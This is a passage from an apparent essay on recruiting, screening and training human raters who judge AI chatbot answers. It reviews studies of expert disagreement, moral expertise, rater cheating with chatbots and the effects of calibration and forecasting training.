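A similar gap appears in work that needs no professional license. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 American crowdworkers classified texts that human coders had already classified for published papers. The crowdworkers agreed with those coders less often than AI models did, on both the more and the less reliable tasks. They also disagreed with one another more on texts that the original coders had disagreed about. Lack of knowledge could explain the gap, but so could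 carelessness or too little practice with the coding scheme.

### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

If laypeople miss things that clinicians notice, the obvious remedy is to hire clinicians. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They wrote 90 messages of the kind a troubled user might send, varying how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) answered each message, producing 360 responses. Three certified psychiatrists scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy, potential harm, and how clearly the chatbot stated its own limits. The scales described each score in detail. Before starting, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, rating practice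 examples and discussing their differences.

The psychiatrists still agreed poorly. The intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight factors. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.40 is poor. Responses about suicide and self-harm produced some of the widest disagreement, and those about ADHD produced the least. In the researchers' breakdown, disagreement was marginally wider for responses that might reinforce hallucinations than for those about suicide. The differences between topics were small, with an average deviation of 0.60 points for suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for ADHD.

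The ICCs are low partly because of what the psychiatrists were rating. If four capable models all give fairly good answers, the answers differ little in quality, so even modest differences between raters make up most of the variation. An average deviation of about half a point on a five-point scale is less alarming than an ICC of 0.27. But the gap between raters was large by any measure on one factor, how well the chatbot set out its limits. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 on this factor, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A gave a 4.

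The raters explained their scores in interviews afterward. Rater C gave high marks only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if it did not pose as a therapist and suggested professional help. More broadly, Rater A asked first whether a response could hurt someone. Rater B worried that a safe but cold answer would make the person close the chat and not try again. Rater C, who stressed cultural context, pointed out that the chatbot has no information about the user's circumstances or whom they could turn to. Rater B also said that nothing like a blood test exists for a good response. Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are coherent clinical philosophies and that averaging them produces a standard nobody holds.

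Three raters are enough to show that certified specialists with a shared rubric and a calibration session can fail to agree, but too few to show how common each philosophy is or whether another three would be as far apart. Only one rater represents each philosophy, so the study can't separate the effect of the philosophy from that rater's habits. The psychiatrists explained their standards after rating, and people don't always describe their own judgments accurately. Nobody rated the same response twice, so some of the disagreement may come from individual raters' inconsistency. The paper also defines 5 on the harm scales as best in one place and most harmful in another, which casts doubt on its claim that Rater C saw the most danger in the responses.

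Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would have helped, because one expert would have to give up a defensible view of good care. Their argument is convincing if the developer wants to know what psychiatrists think. If the developer only wants its own policy applied, it could add a sentence to the rubric on whether a chatbot must state that it is an AI, and Raters A and C could both follow it. A sentence like that wouldn't settle how much risk to accept when someone mentions suicide.

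### Where experts agree

Experts agree more about emotional support when the question is narrower. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues had three experts and a group of crowdworkers judge 200 conversations on 21 questions. The typical kappa between experts was 0.58, but it was higher for two things a reader can point to in the text: 0.76 for whether a response tried to explore the other person's experience, and 0.77 for how much practical advice it gave. It fell to 0.29 for whether the response communicated an understanding of that experience. The crowdworkers were less reliable overall, and they mostly matched the experts on different questions from those on which the experts agreed with one another. Even a question that experts answer consistently may therefore need expert raters.

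HealthBench, a much larger test in medicine, includes 60,896 judgments in which 186 physicians marked whether an answer met a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians split on 22.5% of cases. They marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people who did so at random would split on only about 35%. Corrected for chance, the physicians' agreement is a kappa of roughly 0.36.

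Unlike the psychiatrists, these physicians did not differ much in how strict they were. Differences in strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. A developer would gain almost nothing by dropping the harshest or most lenient physicians. But the 2.4% figure does not measure accuracy, since two physicians can pass the same share of answers while one is right far more often.

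Borgohain and Mariathas had more success explaining disagreement when they looked at the cases. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the user's message was ambiguous or lacked information, compared with 13.4% where medicine had no settled answer and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. This suggests that the test was partly responsible, and that a fuller description of the patient would probably improve agreement more than a more distinguished physician would. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark graded by two groups of physicians, points to a related difficulty. Its hard cases were often plausible answers that left out something important, such as when to treat the problem as an emergency.

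Most of the disagreement in HealthBench remains unexplained, and some of it may arise because a physician would grade the same case differently on another occasion. No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody can measure this directly. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of pathologists who looked at the same breast biopsies on two occasions. For borderline abnormal cells, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

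Agreement is no higher among professionals in other fields. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues had professionals compare finished pieces of work, such as reports and spreadsheets, from their own occupation. These graders spent more than an hour on each comparison and agreed with one another 71% of the time, with a tie counting as half agreement with a win or a loss. Graders choosing at random would agree 50% of the time if they never declared ties, and 56% if they chose win, loss and tie equally often. The graders agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a human professional's. Models have improved a great deal since then, so expert comparisons have probably become harder and noisier.

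### When to hire experts, and how to pick them

Experts are most worth hiring when an answer is either right or wrong but a layperson couldn't tell which, even with time and a search engine. Checking the tenant's deadline may not require a lawyer, since a careful rater can look it up, but judging whether an unusual lease changes the deadline probably does. Experts can also notice things that laypeople tend to read past, such as a chatbot's endorsement of a one-sided story, if the developer asks about them directly. Ordinary raters already do well on visible matters such as refusals. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers scored 0.94 for refusals on an agreement scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.64 for factual errors.

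When members of a profession disagree about a standard, a developer who hires only one of them gets only one side's view. A developer who hires a single psychiatrist like Rater C will get consistent ratings and may never learn that Rater A would have passed most of the same responses. To discover the disagreement, the developer needs several experts and a record of which verdict each one gave.

None of these projects compared how well credentials and work samples predict good rating, so the case for work samples is an inference. A credential is evidence that someone knows a field, but weak evidence that they will apply a particular rubric as the developer intends, since the three psychiatrists all held the same certification. A work sample tests both together, on the material the rater will see. Someone has to mark it, though, and a developer who knows no medicine can't tell whether an applicant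 has judged a dose correctly. Credentials are therefore most useful for finding the first few experts, who can then write and mark the test for everyone else.

The test should have dozens of items instead of three, most with answers that the experts consider settled, and applicants should take a new test when they move to a different subject. It also has to measure the applicant's own ability. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* disabled copying and pasting and added checks for bots, because an online worker can now easily ask an AI model for the answers.

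## Choosing raters for moral judgment and good faith

An applicant who passes every knowledge test may still see nothing wrong with threatening the landlord. That applicant lacks moral judgment, or at least disagrees with the developer about what is right. Another may object to the threat but, once hired, paste each item into a chatbot and submit its answers. This is a lack of good faith, which means doing the work honestly when nobody checks. Moral judgment and good faith are different qualities, so a developer needs separate ways of looking for each.

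### Whose moral judgment to use

One option is to choose people of proven moral judgment. For *MoReBench* (2025), a test of AI moral reasoning, researchers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, 64% of them with doctorates. In the earlier *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell pointed to "superforecasters", amateurs who for years predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals. There might also be "superjudges", but they would be harder to identify. Researchers could find superforecasters by checking their forecasts against what happened, whereas no later event will show whether a rater judged the threat to the landlord correctly. Irving and Askell suggested comparing a candidate's verdicts with those of other judges, of people given more time to think, or of known experts. That works only if the majority, reflection or expertise leads to better verdicts.

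Disagreement among experts is also a problem. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from one medical ethicist. She scored how strongly each possible response to a case engaged four duties, including respect for the patient's autonomy, and said which response was right. The program needed a single right answer for every case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and at best it could predict what this one would say.

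A second option is a representative sample of the public. Its supporters can argue that nobody has the standing to decide who is wise on behalf of everyone a chatbot will affect, and this argument doesn't require ordinary people to judge especially well. The drawback is that a majority can be ill-informed, or indifferent to harm that falls on a minority.

Alternatively, the developer can take responsibility for the values itself, write them into the guidelines and ask raters only to apply them. Outsiders then know whom to blame, and raters need no special wisdom. But this leaves a private company to decide moral questions for millions of users, and raters still use their own values where the guidelines have gaps. The options roughly match the roles of evidence, authority and extension described earlier, and a developer can use different options for different questions.

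Only the first depends on a testable claim, namely that some people judge moral questions better than others and that a developer can identify them.

### Do moral philosophers judge better?

Professional ethicists are the obvious candidates. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order in which philosophers read moral dilemmas changed their verdicts about as much as it changed other people's. This might be because the philosophers weren't specialists in these dilemmas, had no settled view or answered too quickly. They tested all three explanations in a follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects.

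Participants read about a runaway boxcar that would kill five people. In one version, someone could flip a switch to divert it onto a track where it would kill one person. In the other, someone could stop it by pushing a hiker into its path or dropping a person through a trapdoor. Among professors who specialized in ethics, 26% rated the two acts as equally good or bad when they read the switch version first, compared with 56% when they read it second. The shift was smaller among the other philosophers, from 42% to 52%, though this difference between the groups could be due to chance.

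Wording mattered even more. Participants chose between saving some of the people in danger for certain and taking a gamble that might save all or none. Among philosophers, 32% took the gamble when the options described how many people would "be saved", and 79% did when the same options described how many would "die". The figures for the other academics were 43% and 83%. Half of the participants were told to consider other ways of describing the case and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long, but neither the order effects nor the wording effects shrank.

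One objection is that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the change of answer reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second case a person read, but it didn't. Schwitzgebel (2015) concluded that expert judgments this easily swayed may be too unstable to support philosophical theories. When raters all see the items in the same order, order effects push their verdicts the same way and become a systematic error. If the developer shuffles the items for each rater, much of the error averages out.

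Later evidence is slightly more favorable to philosophers. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) tested five kinds of misleading wording. One case asked whether a man should divert a shark from five swimmers toward a fisherman. Laypeople's answers depended on whether the question mentioned the five being saved or the fisherman being killed, while philosophers' answers didn't change significantly. But Wiegmann later accepted in a discussion that this result would not remain significant after correcting for the number of tests. The overall difference between the groups wasn't significant either.

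Puzzle cases like these measure whether a verdict is stable, not whether someone would notice a moral problem in an ordinary chatbot answer, which is closer to a rater's work. For *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues wrote 12 everyday stories that hid the morally important details among irrelevant ones. Philosophers, laypeople and six AI models gave responses identifying what mattered in each story, how much and why, and reached a verdict. Then 586 laypeople compared the responses without knowing who had written them.

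The philosophers did not do significantly better than the laypeople on any measure. They scored 0.10 points higher on drawing clear conclusions, which under the Bradley-Terry model means that assessors would prefer the philosopher's response about 52% of the time. The study is only weak evidence that ethical training is useless, because laypeople judged the responses and may have missed what a specialist would admire. The researchers also used only the best of three or more responses to each story, which may have hidden a difference between typical members of the two groups.

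The AI results suggest how to write a better test for raters. In an earlier experiment with published dilemmas, where the wording made the moral issue plain, every model did at least as well as the laypeople. On the new stories, three of the six models were significantly worse than the laypeople at spotting what mattered. These models are now old, but the lesson about the test still holds. To check whether applicants will notice an unethical suggestion, such as threatening a landlord, the work sample should hide it in an otherwise helpful answer instead of asking outright whether it is wrong.

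### Moral experts as raters

Few studies have had moral experts do the rater's task. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), people compared two answers to real dilemmas from a New York Times advice column. The columnist, philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, wrote one and GPT-4 wrote the other, and raters didn't know which was which. Laypeople preferred the AI's advice 59.6% of the time, business students 51.3%, and an expert panel of academics and clergy 55.5%. Only 11 experts made these comparisons, so their true preference for the AI could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 75%. The study found no sign that moral experts choose differently from laypeople, but it could easily have missed a large difference.

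Style complicates comparisons of moral advice. Scientific American reported an earlier study in which 900 online evaluators rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral and trustworthy than Appiah's. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to another study of this kind, argues that the models' writing style accounts for the high ratings. Meincke and colleagues tried to remove this advantage by giving GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's prose to imitate. Developers who ask raters to judge moral advice face the same problem, because a reward model trained on the ratings can't separate approval of the reasoning from approval of the tone.

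Experts may be more useful for listing the considerations that a good answer should cover. Experts did this for *MoReBench* by writing rubrics, but Zhu and Lazar (2026) report in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that 44% of these rubrics broke the benchmark's own requirement that criteria be general. Rewriting them to meet that requirement raised the AI models' scores by 18.4 points on average, so the models' low scores were partly due to badly written criteria.

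Zhu and Lazar also asked AI models to write rubrics for the same dilemmas. Those from three leading models covered 84–89% of the points in the human rubrics, and AI-written rubrics contained more than twice as many points missing from the human rubrics as the human rubrics contained points missing from the AI ones. The coverage figures are less impressive than they look, because even Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, reached 81%, though its essays on the same dilemmas scored only 54%. A long list of considerations will include most of another list, and weighing the considerations takes more skill than listing them. Still, a developer who pays philosophers to write rubrics should have someone check the results, and could use an AI model to suggest points the philosophers missed.

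This evidence shows that a philosophy degree is poor evidence of the ability a developer wants, though it doesn't prove that everyone judges moral questions equally well. A work sample might be better, provided it asks for reasons as well as verdicts. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon and Centa Strahovnik (2026) collected verdicts and reasons for 500 moral questions. AI models often matched the human majority's verdict but differed from people in how much they stressed grounds such as harm, respect and keeping promises. Two applicants could likewise agree that a lie was wrong, one because it broke a promise and the other because it hurt someone, and then disagree on a case where keeping a promise would hurt someone.

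### How moral outlook shifts harm labels

A developer who doesn't select raters for their moral views will still hire people who have them. The largest study on this, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate the offensiveness of social media comments on a five-point scale. Participants also completed a questionnaire on six moral concerns, including care (avoiding harm to others) and purity (avoiding physical or spiritual degradation).

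People in the Arab countries and Latin America gave the highest ratings on average, and those in Oceania and East Asia the lowest. Giving half the participants a definition of extreme offensiveness narrowed the regional differences but didn't remove them. But region and country together explained only 3.6% of the variation in ratings, while differences between individuals explained 39.5%. Recruiting evenly across regions therefore addresses only a small part of the disagreement.

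Moral concerns explain a little of the rest. A person who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, and for purity the figure was 0.05. Much of the individual variation must come from something else, perhaps how people use the scale or how carefully they read.

Other studies find similar patterns. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), raters judged the safety of AI-generated images and commented on them. Comments that expressed concern for care, equality or purity were associated with higher harm ratings, and those about care or purity were also associated with slightly lower agreement. *PluriHarms* (2026) found that people who had met more abuse online gave higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. A company could therefore make its model look safer by recruiting more raters from those last three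 groups, without telling anyone to be lenient.

Severity is only part of a rater's outlook. A rater may care about the same things as everyone else and react more strongly, or may care about different things. Chun (2026), in *Moral Orientation and Calibration*, separates the two. The method estimates how strongly each of six moral concerns predicts the severity scores of a panel of human annotators, which gives a list of six weights, R. It does the same for one judge, human or AI, to get a second list, C. Then

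orientation = ½(1 + cos φ)

where φ is the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows in six dimensions. A score of 1 means that the judge gives the concerns the same relative weights as the panel, and 0 means the exact opposite. The calibration error is the square root of the average squared difference between the six pairs of weights.

Suppose the panel gives harm a weight of 0.4, unfairness 0.2 and everything else zero. Rater A gives them 0.8 and 0.4, which is the same balance at twice the strength, so A has a perfect orientation of 1 but a calibration error of 0.18. Rater B gives harm 0.2 and unfairness 0.4, for an orientation of 0.9 and a calibration error of only 0.12. A developer who checked only the size of the errors would prefer B, even though halving every score would correct A's ratings and no similar rescaling would correct B's.

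In Chun's data, which came from a collection of hate speech ratings, orientation and calibration error were closely linked in people, and annotators with a better orientation had a much smaller calibration error. As orientation improved among 40 AI judges, calibration error fell only about a fifth as steeply. Chun concludes that the two skills are more separable in AI judges, although the AI judges' points lie closer to their fitted line than the human points do to theirs, so the relationship is at least as consistent. If the human result holds elsewhere, a developer should be wary of assuming that an unusually severe rater merely uses the scale differently. That rater may also be weighing different things, which subtracting a point from every score would not correct.

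### Screening out cruel or fanatical values

Developers have no business correcting many of these differences, but some people have very bad values. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposes, as one target for AI training, the answers people would give if they had all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time to think, and help in seeing their own biases. Irving and Askell expected some disagreement to remain even then, and some of it might come from cruelty. A sadist who endorses his own sadism could reason without error and still enjoy others' pain. A fanatic whose creed forbids doubt might refuse to reflect in this way, and may regard the suffering of outsiders as deserved. Better information and more careful reading wouldn't improve either person's ratings.

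A few such people would have little influence on a majority verdict in a large group whose members all do about the same amount of rating. But a few people often do most of the rating, as in Anthropic's 2022 project. One rater with vicious views about a minority could then supply a large share of the comparisons that mention that minority.

Employers could screen applicants for their values, but whoever writes the screen can define fanaticism as disagreement with themselves. A question meant to catch religious extremists may exclude ordinary believers, and a company that dislikes criticism could call its critics extreme. A screen can also exclude whole regions without mentioning them. *D3CODE* (2024) sorted raters into six groups by their answers to a moral questionnaire. Most people in the group that endorsed every concern most strongly came from South Asia, sub-Saharan Africa and the Arab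 world. The group that endorsed the concerns least came mostly from Western Europe, Oceania and East Asia. A cutoff anywhere on that questionnaire would change which regions the raters come from. Irving and Askell themselves warned that any filter for good judges would need careful scrutiny for bias.

Some precautions carry less risk. A developer can limit how much of the data any one rater supplies, which reduces the influence of extreme views without asking anyone what they believe. It can test applicants on extreme cases from the job, such as whether a chatbot should encourage someone to torture an animal for fun, and leave out questions about religion or politics. It should publish the test and report who fails it. Applicants can still hide cruel views by giving the expected answers, but they could do the same on a broader questionnaire.

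### How often raters cheat

A dishonest rater may click at random, let someone else use their account, or have a chatbot do the work. How common this is depends heavily on the setting.

Random clicking seems rare in short academic studies. Across their two experiments, Kilov and colleagues excluded 13 of about 1,190 participants (1.1%) for always choosing the first option or always choosing the second. That rule would miss people who clicked at random, but both surveys ended with an instruction to select the second option, which a random clicker would fail half the time. The researchers report that nobody failed, so there can't have been many random clickers.

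Unpaid raters can be less careful than paid ones, even when they come from a prestigious course. Meincke and colleagues discarded any response that came less than 20 seconds after the dilemma appeared. This removed 3% of the responses from paid online participants, 15% of those from students on an elite business course, who had volunteered, and none from the experts, who had received a $250 gift card for themselves or a charity. Pay may not explain the difference, since the groups differed in many other ways.

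Chatbot use is far more common, at least when the task involves writing. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarize medical abstracts, recorded their keystrokes and ran the summaries through a detector. They estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model, though only 44 people took part. In a larger follow-up, the estimate was about 30%, and it fell by roughly half when the researchers asked workers not to use AI and made copying harder. In a 2025 study by Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 34% of participants on the recruitment site Prolific admitted using AI to answer open-ended survey questions.

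These figures may not apply to raters who only choose between two answers. These raters gain less from using a chatbot, since a click takes little effort, but they are harder to catch because they leave no text to examine. In 2026, Cox reported that people training OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work.

The best-known case from a data firm concerns Scale AI's work for Google in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, the business magazine Inc. reported on internal documents describing contributors who submitted so much gibberish, false information and chatbot-written text that staff struggled to keep it out. Scale disputed the article and said it had safeguards to remove spam before delivery. The documents show that a large firm with strong reasons to prevent cheating had trouble doing so, but not how much bad work reached Google or affected its models.

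Account sharing is harder to count because the work may look normal. It undoes every earlier step in hiring, since the person who passed the test isn't the person doing the rating. Raters can also sabotage ratings, and a developer should plan for that as it would for any insider threat.

Chatbot use by raters is particularly damaging to moral ratings. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compared people and AI models on 1,618 dilemmas from an online advice forum. When people largely agreed, the models matched the spread of their verdicts well. When people were evenly split, even the best combination of models missed the human share of "acceptable" verdicts by about 30 percentage points, and single models often gave the same verdict every time. The models also drew on fewer values. Their ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared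 with 35.2% for people's ten most common.

If a third of a representative panel secretly consulted chatbots like these, its ratings would look normal on easy questions, but on contested ones the panel would seem more united than the public it represented. The developer would mistake an AI model's tendencies for a moral consensus, and collecting more ratings the same way wouldn't reveal the error.

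### Can a developer screen for honesty?

Asking applicants about their principles is a poor way to predict their conduct. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, compared ethicists with other philosophers on 17 measures, including several of honesty or diligence when nobody is likely to check.

| Behavior | Ethicists | Other philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Appeared at a conference without a record of paying the fee | 26% | 24% |
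| Gave at least one suspicious answer in a survey | 56% | 56% |
| Did not reply to an email that seemed to come from a student | 38% | 41% |

Across all the measures, the researchers counted 20.8% of the ethicists' observed acts as breaches of a norm, and 21.1% of the other philosophers'. In their survey, the ethicists held stricter moral views than the other professors but were no more likely to follow them. For example, 60% of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, and 37% said they had eaten some at their last evening meal. Many of the measures are trivial, and professors aren't gig workers. Even so, if a career studying ethics doesn't make people more likely to pay a conference fee, an essay question about integrity is unlikely to identify honest raters.

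Even a test that predicts cheating would reject many honest people when few applicants are cheats. If 50 of 1,000 applicants would cheat, a test that catches 80% of cheats but also flags 10% of honest people would reject 40 cheats and 95 honest applicants. About seven in ten of those rejected would be honest. The test would also cut the share of cheats among those hired from 5% to about 1%. A developer with plenty of applicants might accept that trade-off, though the honest people it rejects would have good reason to object.

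A developer can change raters' working conditions more easily than their character. The follow-up study by Veselovsky's team roughly halved chatbot use by asking workers not to use chatbots and making it less convenient, without selecting anyone. A developer can also verify a rater's identity during the work, not only at hiring, and state plainly which tools are allowed. Bonuses for honest work may help too. Background questionnaires won't help much, since personal traits barely predict which raters will be inconsistent. The most useful evidence of a rater's honesty is how they behaved on earlier work that they didn't know anyone would check.

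### When a rater thinks the guidelines are wrong

An honest rater, unlike a cheat, can face a conflict between the guidelines and her own judgment. Suppose the guidelines tell raters to prefer answers that don't alarm users, and a rater who used to be a nurse thinks following this rule is dangerous for someone with unexplained symptoms. She could follow the rule anyway or quietly choose the answer she thinks is safer. She could also refuse the item, complain or resign.

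Quietly breaking a rule is a bad way for a rater to object to it, though it is tempting because it seems to protect the user. The developer can't distinguish her from someone who misread the rule or clicked at random. If the project uses gold questions written by the designers, she will fail them and lose the work, and the developer won't learn why she disagreed.

When a rater disagrees with the developer's policy, her duty to the developer depends on what her ratings are meant to represent. If her job is to apply the policy, she should apply it or decline the item, and say openly that she thinks the policy is wrong. If the developer has asked for her medical knowledge or her vote as a member of the public, her disagreement is what it is paying for, and a rule that suppresses it spoils the data.

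To make open dissent easy, a developer can add a second field beside each verdict where raters can write that their answer fits the rule but the rule gives a bad result in this case. The training data stays consistent, and the developer learns which rules trouble people who have read them closely. Raters will use the field only if they don't lose money or future work by doing so, so someone other than the manager who scores their performance should read the comments. Raters also need to be able to skip an item on grounds of conscience without losing pay.

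A developer who offers neither will still have raters who seem content with the guidelines, because those who object strongly will leave or learn to keep quiet. When they leave, the developer is unintentionally selecting the remaining raters by their values, just as it would with a questionnaire. Recording why raters resign or skip items would at least show the developer which views it is losing.

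## Training raters and keeping their attention

A well-meaning rater who knows tenancy law still has to learn how a project wants its guidelines applied. She may not realize that an answer with a wrong deadline should get a low rating even if the rest is excellent. Once she has learned this, she may forget it after a few thousand items. Developers routinely use training to teach raters how to apply the guidelines and regular checks to catch lapses, but few projects have tested whether these methods work.

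### A training sequence

Recent projects differ in detail. Put together, their steps make a sequence like this:

1. The rater reads the guidelines along with worked examples, including borderline ones.
2. The rater judges a practice set alone. For *MultiWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark in which people judge videos, each annotator completed 30 practice items covering every scale and type of response.
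3. A trainer goes through the mistakes and explains them. In *When Reviews Disagree* (2026), annotators looked for contradictions between peer reviews of scientific papers. They labeled 25 pairs of reviews, received individual feedback, and then repeated the exercise twice with new pairs.
4. Raters who judged the same items meet to discuss their differences. For *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three raters scored five conversations without seeing one another's scores, then reviewed their disagreements with a moderator, one scale at a time. They recorded the agreed interpretations only informally, so a rater hired later would have had little to learn from. It is safer to write them into the guidelines.
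5. The rater takes a qualifying test on new items. *Help Me Write a Story* (2025) used three stories that experts had already labeled, far fewer than a reliable test needs.
6. Checks continue during the work. The *MultiWorldBench* team inspected 20% of each batch and gave the whole batch to a different annotator if more than 10% of the inspected judgments were wrong.

Raters should record their practice verdicts before discussing them. Otherwise the trainer can't tell who misunderstood a rule and who went along with a confident colleague.

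### What training achieves

Most projects compare raters before and after training, without a control group that did the same work untrained. For *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), seven reviewers each judged about 400 items before a calibration round and about 400 more after it. Their average agreement with the reference answers rose from 73.6% to 77.4%. Two reviewers gained 7.8 points, while one lost 0.9 points and left the panel. With 400 items per round, one person's score could easily move three or four points by chance, so several of the individual changes mean little. The reviewers who gained most had started near the bottom, where scores tend to rise on a second measurement even without training. Calibration probably helped, but practice might have helped as much.

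Other projects report similarly modest results. Annotators for *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) divided citizens' contributions to public consultations into separate arguments. They met a third of the way through to discuss their differences, and their average disagreement about where to divide the text fell from 0.10 to 0.08. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts scored conversations for skill in conflict resolution and project management. After several rounds of calibration, their agreement (kappa) was still only 0.45 to 0.64.

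In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) studied what people learn from annotating. After a training session, 25 annotators labeled techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-generated dialogues about pressure on teenagers. Each labeled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, then the original 30 again from scratch. By the end they took 5.9 minutes per dialogue instead of 6.6 and felt more certain of their answers. But agreement between them barely changed, with Krippendorff's alpha going from 0.319 to 0.327, a difference that chance could explain. Agreement rose slightly among the psychologists and communication experts and not at all among the parents, teachers and teenagers.

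The researchers also gave the labels to AI models as examples, and the later labels worked slightly better. With 30 examples, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.536 using the later labels and 0.521 using the earlier ones, where 1 is a perfect match. But the researchers scored the models against labels the same annotators had produced in the middle round. The later labels may have done better only because they were closer to the annotators' settled habits, whether or not those habits were right. Growing speed and confidence therefore don't show that a rater is getting better.

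How feedback reaches raters may matter more than how much they get. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups of annotators who wrote test conversations with a chatbot and corrected its answers. Seven annotators worked inside IBM and could message the researchers directly. Another 40 worked for an outside firm, where an intermediary passed on instructions and feedback. In a pilot, both groups wrote conversations that were too easy, correcting only one or two answers in each. After feedback, the IBM group corrected 7.0 answers per conversation and the outside group 3.0. Reviewers later accepted 87% of the IBM group's conversations and 69% of the outside group's.

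The two groups started at the same level, so direct feedback is a plausible cause of the gap. But the IBM annotators also had more experience and earned an hourly wage, while the outside group earned money only for accepted conversations. The IBM annotators also reviewed the work, so they may have favored their own style. Many developers hire raters through data firms, so a comparison that varied only how directly developers communicate with raters would be valuable.

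### The Good Judgment Project

The best evidence that brief training can improve judgment comes from forecasting. Between 2011 and 2015, the Good Judgment Project recruited volunteers for tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies. The volunteers gave probabilities for events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012.

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe the first two years in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. If someone gives an event a 90% chance, the score is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 if it happens and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions gives a score of 0.5.

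The researchers randomly assigned people to receive training or none, and to work alone or in online teams. The most effective training took about 45 minutes. It taught people to check how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence. In the second year, the researchers also put the superforecasters, the top 2% from the first year, into five elite teams of 12. These are the average scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question's life:

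| Condition | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Team, no training | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Team, probability training | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Superforecasters in elite teams | – | 0.19 |

Teams helped more than training, and the elite teams did best by a wide margin. Their score doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because no equally good group worked alone or in ordinary teams. The superforecasters on the elite teams also updated more often, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in regular teams. But their scores did not fall back toward the average in the second year, as they would have if the first year's success had been luck.

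*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers all four years of the training experiment. Training of no more than an hour improved Brier scores by 6–12% in each of the four years. Experience from an earlier tournament did not help by itself. In the second year, untrained veterans and untrained newcomers both scored 0.39, and in the third year the veterans did slightly worse. People who returned to the same question and revised their forecasts were more accurate, but this is only a correlation, and keener forecasters may revise more.

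The project's results may also help in choosing raters. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) lists open-mindedness among the traits that predicted accuracy, along with cognitive ability and political knowledge. But in Chang and colleagues' analysis, open-mindedness and perseverance did not reliably predict accuracy, while numeracy and a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers predicted it in all four years. If these results carry over to rating, a reasoning test would probably be more useful than a personality questionnaire.

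Forecasters' training carries over best to rating when an answer is right or wrong. A trainer can show a rater the statute and prove that she accepted the wrong deadline, much as events prove a forecaster wrong. For tone or empathy, the trainer can only show that someone else judged differently. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* takes the Good Judgment Project as a model for training judges of AI debates, but acknowledges this problem, because developers would train the AI directly on the truth if it were available. Irving and Askell suggest starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judges don't. Researchers would then need to find out whether the skill transfers to questions without known answers.

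The gain from teams is harder to carry over to raters. Forecasters benefited from sharing news and arguments, but raters who confer no longer give independent verdicts. A developer could still have raters discuss difficult items after recording their own answers, and keep the results from before and after the discussion. The forecasters were also unusual. About two-thirds had some postgraduate education, and they took part for a small payment that didn't depend on accuracy. The same hour of training might help less educated raters more than it helped the forecasters, or be less useful to people working mainly for money.

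### Agreement without validity

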